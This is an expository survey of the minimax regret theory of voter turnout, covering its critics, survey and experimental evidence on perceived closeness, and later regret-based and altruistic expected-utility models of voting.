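In *Closeness Counts Only in Horseshoes and Dancing*, Ferejohn and Fiorina complained that decision theorists "tend to move a bit too easily" between prescriptive and descriptive uses of a model. They did not defend minimax regret as good advice. They already knew the street-crossing examples, which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had discussed in a 1957 textbook, and considered them "not telling when one works in the descriptive mode". They thought it unfruitful to argue in advance about whether the model was plausible, and turned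 to survey data.

Ferejohn and Fiorina also cited recent experiments that cast doubt on expected utility as a description of behaviour. In one series, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people would choose one gamble over another yet put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If people don't reliably maximize expected utility in a laboratory, critics can't assume that voters do so on election day.

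The distinction is sound, since a rule can be terrible advice and still describe what people do. But most of the objections also derive a false prediction from minimax regret. People cross streets and drive on freeways, so they are not using the rule for those decisions. Ferejohn and Fiorina could answer that people use different rules for different decisions, but they would then have to explain why people use this one for voting. According to Hovi, the explanation must show that the usual rules break down when applied to voting, and that people are then most likely to turn to minimax regret. He thought he could show the first, but he found no sound theoretical basis for the second.

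Insurance makes the problem worse because, like voting, it takes a small sacrifice to protect against a rare and serious loss. A minimax regret chooser would insure her house against floods and earthquakes, since losing it uninsured would be far worse than wasting the premium. Yet Geys notes that most people do not buy such insurance, even when it is priced below the average payout. It is unclear why people who leave their homes uninsured against unlikely disasters would vote to guard against an unlikely tie.

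The distinction weakens Tullock's objection least, because almost nobody writes in their own name. Ferejohn and Fiorina called his point "imaginative" and answered it separately, in an appendix. The simplest way to answer it is to restrict the model to the candidates printed on the ballot. Voters surely do think about elections that way, but largely because they know that a write-in candidate has practically no chance, and a minimax regret voter is supposed to decide without judging probabilities.

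The reply partly succeeds against Beck and against Mayer and Good. A citizen may know that her vote is very unlikely to matter and still act without regard to that knowledge, in which case the model would predict her behaviour correctly. But it would then do little to justify that behaviour. If she is sure that P is below 1 in 12,500 and acts exactly as she would if it were 1/2, she is making poor use of what she knows, unless she has some other reason to vote. Ferejohn and Fiorina did not contradict themselves, however, because they had always meant by "rational" only that her behaviour was purposeful.

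Goodin and Roberts doubted the descriptive claim on different grounds. In Geys's summary, they pointed out that people often excuse a wrong decision by telling themselves it seemed a good idea at the time, so the prospect of regret may have little influence on them. The 1974 model doesn't require anyone to feel regret, but anticipated regret is the most natural explanation of why anyone would act as it predicts.

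Some non-voters do report regret. Li and Majumdar cite a CBS News and *New York Times* poll, taken days after the 2000 presidential election, in which 55 per cent of those who had not voted regretted it. But they point out that many of these people lived in states where the result was not in dispute. In the 1974 table, a citizen who abstains when one candidate is safely ahead has a regret of zero.

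## How the model fared against voters, from 1975 on

Ferejohn and Fiorina answered most of their critics by turning to survey data. Under expected utility, a citizen has more reason to vote if she expects a close election, because closeness raises P, the chance that her vote is pivotal. A minimax regret voter ignores P, so she should be as likely to vote whether she expects a landslide or a tie. Both theories predict higher turnout among people who care more about the result or find it easier to vote, so evidence about either factor does little to separate the theories.

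Expected utility theory also predicts that closeness will matter most to people who care most about who wins, and not at all to people who are indifferent. This is because the theory multiplies P by B, the benefit from the favourite's victory.

### The 1975 analysis

In *Closeness Counts Only in Horseshoes and Dancing*, Ferejohn and Fiorina used the Survey Research Center's national surveys of presidential elections up to 1964. They left out 1968 because it was a three-candidate race, and they did not have the 1972 data. They divided respondents into those who expected a landslide or a win "by quite a lot" and those who expected a narrow win or an even race. They also separated people who cared about the result from people who cared only a little or not at all. On a further scale, probably the one for citizen duty, they separated respondents who scored zero from everyone else.

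Ferejohn and Fiorina concluded that minimax regret fitted the surveys better than expected utility did, and their title refers to the finding about closeness. But both models failed when they used people's reports after the 1960 election of whether they had voted. They also acknowledged that *The American Voter*, a classic 1960 survey study, had reported an interaction between closeness and preference in 1956, as expected utility theory predicts.

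Finding no effect of closeness is weak support for minimax regret in particular, because people who vote purely out of duty ignore closeness too. An average effect of zero could also hide opposite reactions, with closeness making some people more likely to vote and others less likely. Fiorina had developed a model in which some people are less likely to vote the closer they think the race is, although he judged this group to be small.

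A deeper problem with the test is that, with realistic probabilities, expected utility theory also predicts that closeness makes almost no difference. Suppose a citizen has $1,000 at stake, and news of a tightening race raises her pivot probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. After halving for ties, the expected value of her vote rises from 0.0005 cents to 0.005 cents. If voting costs her $10, she stays home either way. Closeness can separate the two theories only if voters greatly overestimate P, as Riker and Ordeshook thought they did.

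### Later evidence on closeness

Riker and Ordeshook had reached a different result using surveys of the 1952, 1956 and 1960 elections. They compared groups of people who cared equally about the outcome and had a similar sense of duty but differed in whether they expected a close race. In 15 of 18 comparisons, turnout was higher among those expecting a close race. If closeness had no effect, a result at least that lopsided would occur by chance about four times in a thousand. But according to Sanders (1980), in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, the differences in turnout were extremely small.

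Sanders applied the same method to 1,734 respondents from the 1972 survey and added a measure of cost. The measure was higher for people who lived in rural areas, had less education or income, or had recently moved.

| Factor | Comparisons in the predicted direction | Average difference in turnout (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference between the candidates | 34 of 36 | 11.8 |
| Sense of duty | 15 of 18 | 12.4 |
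| Cost of voting | 30 of 36 | 9.4 |
| Expected closeness | 11 of 18 | 1.7 |

Chance would produce 11 or more successes out of 18 about a quarter of the time. Sanders suggested there might be "a bit of the 'minimax regretter' in all of us". Strength of preference mattered most among people with high voting costs. This also fits the 1974 model, in which a citizen who can vote easily will do so even if she cares only slightly, while one with high costs needs a strong preference. But duty, which the model leaves out, mattered about as much as preference.

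By 2000, most published studies pointed the other way. The political scientist André Blais counted 33 studies of closeness, of which 28 found that it raised turnout. Dowding gives the breakdown:

| Type of study | Number | Found that closeness raised turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing places within the United States | 14 | 11 |
| Comparing places within another country | 11 | 11 |
| Following turnout over time | 4 | 4 |
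| Comparing countries | 4 | 2 |

Such a count gives a large, careful study the same weight as a small, poor one, and it leaves out the size of the effect. Dowding concludes that if closeness has an independent effect, it is small. Blais also counted 13 studies of electorate size, of which seven found higher turnout in smaller electorates and six did not. Expected utility theory predicts this relationship because each vote is more likely to be pivotal in a small electorate, while minimax regret predicts no difference.

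Mobilization could also explain the results of the closeness studies. Parties and interest groups spend more on close races and work harder to turn people out, which may bring even minimax regret voters to the polls. If voting costs such a voter $10 and she has $30 at stake, she abstains, because she needs a stake of more than $40. If a party volunteer drives her to the polls and cuts her cost to $5, the threshold falls to $20, so she votes. Turnout would then be higher in close races even though no voter had thought about P.

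Researchers can separate the effect of beliefs from that of campaigning by changing what people believe about a race without changing the race itself. During the 2010 elections for governor, researchers surveyed more than 16,000 voters in 13 American states and showed some of them a poll with a narrow margin and others a poll with a wide one. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the election would be, but the researchers found no evidence that believing it was close raised turnout. A second large field experiment had the same result. These experiments are better evidence about voters' reasoning than the correlations in Blais's count, and their results are consistent with Ferejohn and Fiorina's claim that perceived closeness matters little. They don't show that the voters were minimizing regret, since duty or habit would produce the same result.

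### Other tests of the model

Boyd (1980), in *Voter Registration and Turnout in the United States, 1952-1976*, extended both models to include the decision to register and tested them on state-level data. Minimax regret fitted best when he compared states, but neither model was adequate, especially for explaining changes over time. Boyd had no direct state-level measures of preferences, information costs or duty, so he estimated them from the characteristics of each state's population, with what he called only partial success. His result is therefore modest support for minimax regret at best.

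Kimenyi and Romero (2008), in *Tribalism as a Minimax-Regret Strategy*, studied Kenya's December 2007 presidential election. A survey taken two weeks beforehand showed that voters from different ethnic groups expected very different benefits from each candidate's victory, and turnout was related to those expected benefits. Kimenyi and Romero concluded that people voted to avoid the regret of seeing another group's candidate win, and that the result refuted expected utility theory. But that theory also predicts that people with more at stake are more likely to vote.

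Campaign contributions might provide a sharper test. In *Uncertainty and political participation*, Panning (1982) extended the minimax regret model to decisions about how much to give, and found that limiting individual contributions could substantially increase the total. To see how, suppose a candidate's victory is worth $1,000 to a supporter, and any additional sum might be just enough to secure it. If she gives $200, the campaign might have needed $201, so she could regret losing nearly $1,000. The same is true of any other gift below $1,000, and a gift of $1,000 might be wasted. Giving therefore doesn't reduce her largest regret, so she may as well give nothing.

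If the law now limits gifts to $100, she can give the maximum and know that she could not have done more. Her largest regret falls to the $100 she might waste, so she gives $100. An expected utility maximizer would never give more because of a limit unless the limit changed what other people gave.

### Voting for a second choice

Under the 1974 model, a citizen who can't randomize never votes for her second choice. But some people abandon their favourite for a candidate with a better chance of winning. Dowding cites evidence of such strategic voting from Gary Cox (1997) and from Mark Franklin, Richard Niemi and Guy Whitten (1994), and Geys lists it among the basic facts that any theory of turnout should accommodate. These voters can't be following the model, because they choose partly by judging who is likely to win.

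Allowing citizens to randomize doesn't solve the problem. The voter in the earlier example, who values her second choice at 0.8, votes for it with probability 4/9 whether her favourite is leading the polls or far behind, because polls don't affect her regrets. A strategic voter deserts her favourite only when that candidate has little chance of winning.

Minimax regret does better with voters who stay loyal to a hopeless candidate. An expected utility maximizer who cares only about the result should usually abandon such a candidate, yet minor parties still win votes. The model may therefore describe some minor-party supporters, though people who enjoy declaring their true preference would behave the same way.

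### Asking people about regret

Researchers have also asked people directly whether they think as the model supposes. In Kenney and Rice's *An Empirical Examination of the Minimax Hypothesis* (1989), more than a third of the people interviewed said they sometimes worried that their favourite candidate might lose if they abstained. These people were significantly more likely than the others to say they had voted in 1984 and planned to vote in 1986. Kenney and Rice suggested that people may be more likely to use minimax reasoning than expected utility.

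The finding shows that the worry behind the 1974 model occurs to many people, but it is less clear that the worry makes them vote. Someone who weighs probabilities but overestimates her influence could have the same worry, and so could someone who votes out of duty. If little more than a third of people have the worry, it also cannot explain most turnout on its own, since more than half the electorate votes in most national elections.

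Blais and colleagues tried to separate regret from other motives in a 1995 study of students at two Canadian universities. Students who expressed the kind of regret the model describes were more likely to vote, but the link disappeared once the researchers took other motives, such as duty, into account. They concluded that people who already felt obliged to vote rationalized this feeling by imagining how they would feel if their candidate lost by one vote.

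This is plausible, but the statistics alone can't establish it. If some people feel a duty to vote because they expect to regret abstaining, then controlling for duty removes part of regret's real effect from the estimate. Comparing people who differ in both duty and expected regret can't show which came first.

An experiment during the 1993 Canadian federal election gives more direct evidence about duty. Students at two universities heard a ten-minute talk on the rational model of voting and the paradox that so many people vote. The talk reduced their turnout by seven percentage points. If the students had been minimax regret voters, learning that one vote hardly ever matters should have made no difference. If they had been expected utility maximizers who overestimated P, the talk should have worked mainly by correcting their estimates. Instead, it worked mainly by weakening their sense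 of duty, which the presenters had not mentioned. Hearing voting described in terms of costs and benefits apparently led some students to ask whether they were obliged to vote.

### Later theories of regret

Some theorists kept the idea that regret matters but dropped the minimax rule. In 1985 Nicolaus Tideman added remorse and elation, which people feel when they are responsible for what happens to them. Someone whose candidate loses suffers more if she could have prevented the loss. As Geys explains, this doesn't escape the paradox, because a citizen feels the extra emotion only if her decision affected the result, so its value has to be multiplied by P. If P is 1 in 10 million and voting costs $10, the remorse and elation would have to be worth at least $100 million to offset the cost.

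Li and Majumdar avoid this by assuming that people can regret abstaining even when their vote would have changed nothing. In their model, regret is greater when the margin of victory is smaller, when more is at stake, and when the abstainer's candidate loses. A citizen votes if the regret she expects from abstaining exceeds her cost of voting. They assume an electorate so large that P is exactly zero.

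The margin people expect determines how many of them vote, and the margin their votes produce must match the one they expected. Suppose, for example, that the cost of voting follows an exponential distribution with an average of $20, so low costs are more common than high ones. In a dead heat, an abstainer on the losing side would feel $20 worth of regret and one on the winning side $15. Both amounts fall linearly as the margin grows, reaching zero if the margin equals the whole electorate.

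| Division of the electorate | Turnout, larger side | Turnout, smaller side | Overall turnout | Margin, as a share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 to 45 | 53% | 63% | 57% | 0.6% |
| 70 to 30 | 47% | 57% | 50% | 16% |

Turnout is higher in the evenly divided electorate than in the other, and in both it is higher on the losing side. The model also accounts for the many Americans who regretted abstaining in 2000 even though the result in their state was never in doubt.

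Li and Majumdar obtain the effect of closeness by assuming that people regret abstention more after a close result. They justify this by arguing that democratic societies disapprove of abstention, and that an abstainer feels she has let her side down more badly when the result is close. They say their model is closer in spirit to Riker and Ordeshook's duty term than to Ferejohn and Fiorina's minimax regret model.

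### Counting the benefits to everyone

Other writers returned to expected utility and developed Tullock's idea that a citizen may care about what an election does for other people. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, write the benefit of the favourite's victory as

B = B_self + αN·B_soc,

where B_self is the voter's own gain, N is the population, B_soc is the average gain per person and α is the weight she gives to another person's gain compared with her own. The probability that her vote decides the election is K/n, where n is the number of voters and K is about 10 in a close race and lower in a lopsided one. In a large election her own gain hardly counts, so she votes if

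αK(N/n)B_soc > c,

with c here measured in dollars.

In their example, each candidate expects between 47 and 53 per cent of the vote, a third of the population votes, and the better candidate is worth $10 to the average person. One vote then has an expected benefit to society of $250, allowing for the coin toss in a tie. A citizen who values other people's gains a tenth as much as her own should vote if it costs her less than $25.

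In the calculations by Edlin and colleagues, as in Owen and Grofman's, falling turnout makes each vote more likely to be decisive, but the effect stops the fall much sooner. Turnout stays between 20 and 80 per cent even when the importance of the election varies a hundredfold. Part of that turnout comes from people who find voting rewarding in itself. In the cases Edlin and colleagues plot, between 7 and 31 per cent of eligible citizens would vote even if nothing were at stake.

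Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, gives a simpler condition for a citizen who weighs everyone's interests equally. Let b be the average benefit per citizen if the better candidate wins, c the cost of voting in dollars, and d the chance of making or breaking a tie. Voting is rational if b is more than 2c and d is at least 1/N. The proof takes one line:

½ × bN × d ≥ ½b > c.

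If voting costs $10 in a country of 330 million people, the better candidate must be worth more than $20 to the average citizen, and the chance of being pivotal must be at least 1 in 330 million. The average American voter's estimated chance in 2008 was 1 in 60 million, well above that threshold. Barnett argues that the stakes are often high enough too. The American government collects about $10,000 per citizen each year, so a president who spent it 5 per cent more efficiently would be worth $500 to each citizen.

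The two conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a larger benefit can make up for a smaller chance. But either can fail. The candidates may have similar policies, or one group's gains may cancel another's losses. In a safe state, the chance of being pivotal may be far below 1/N. If her chance is exactly 1/N, a citizen who gives others a tenth of the weight she gives herself needs an average benefit of more than $200, rather than $20. She also needs good reason to believe that her candidate is better, because a vote for the worse candidate does expected harm.

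Unlike minimax regret, this theory can explain strategic voting, because a citizen who wants to help others should consider which candidates can win. It also predicts that closeness raises turnout, as most of the studies Blais counted found. The field experiments are harder to reconcile with it. If a poll persuades a public-spirited citizen that her vote is only a tenth as likely to matter, the expected benefit in the example falls from $250 to $25. If she gives other people's gains a tenth of the weight of her own, she should then pay no more than $2.50 to vote.
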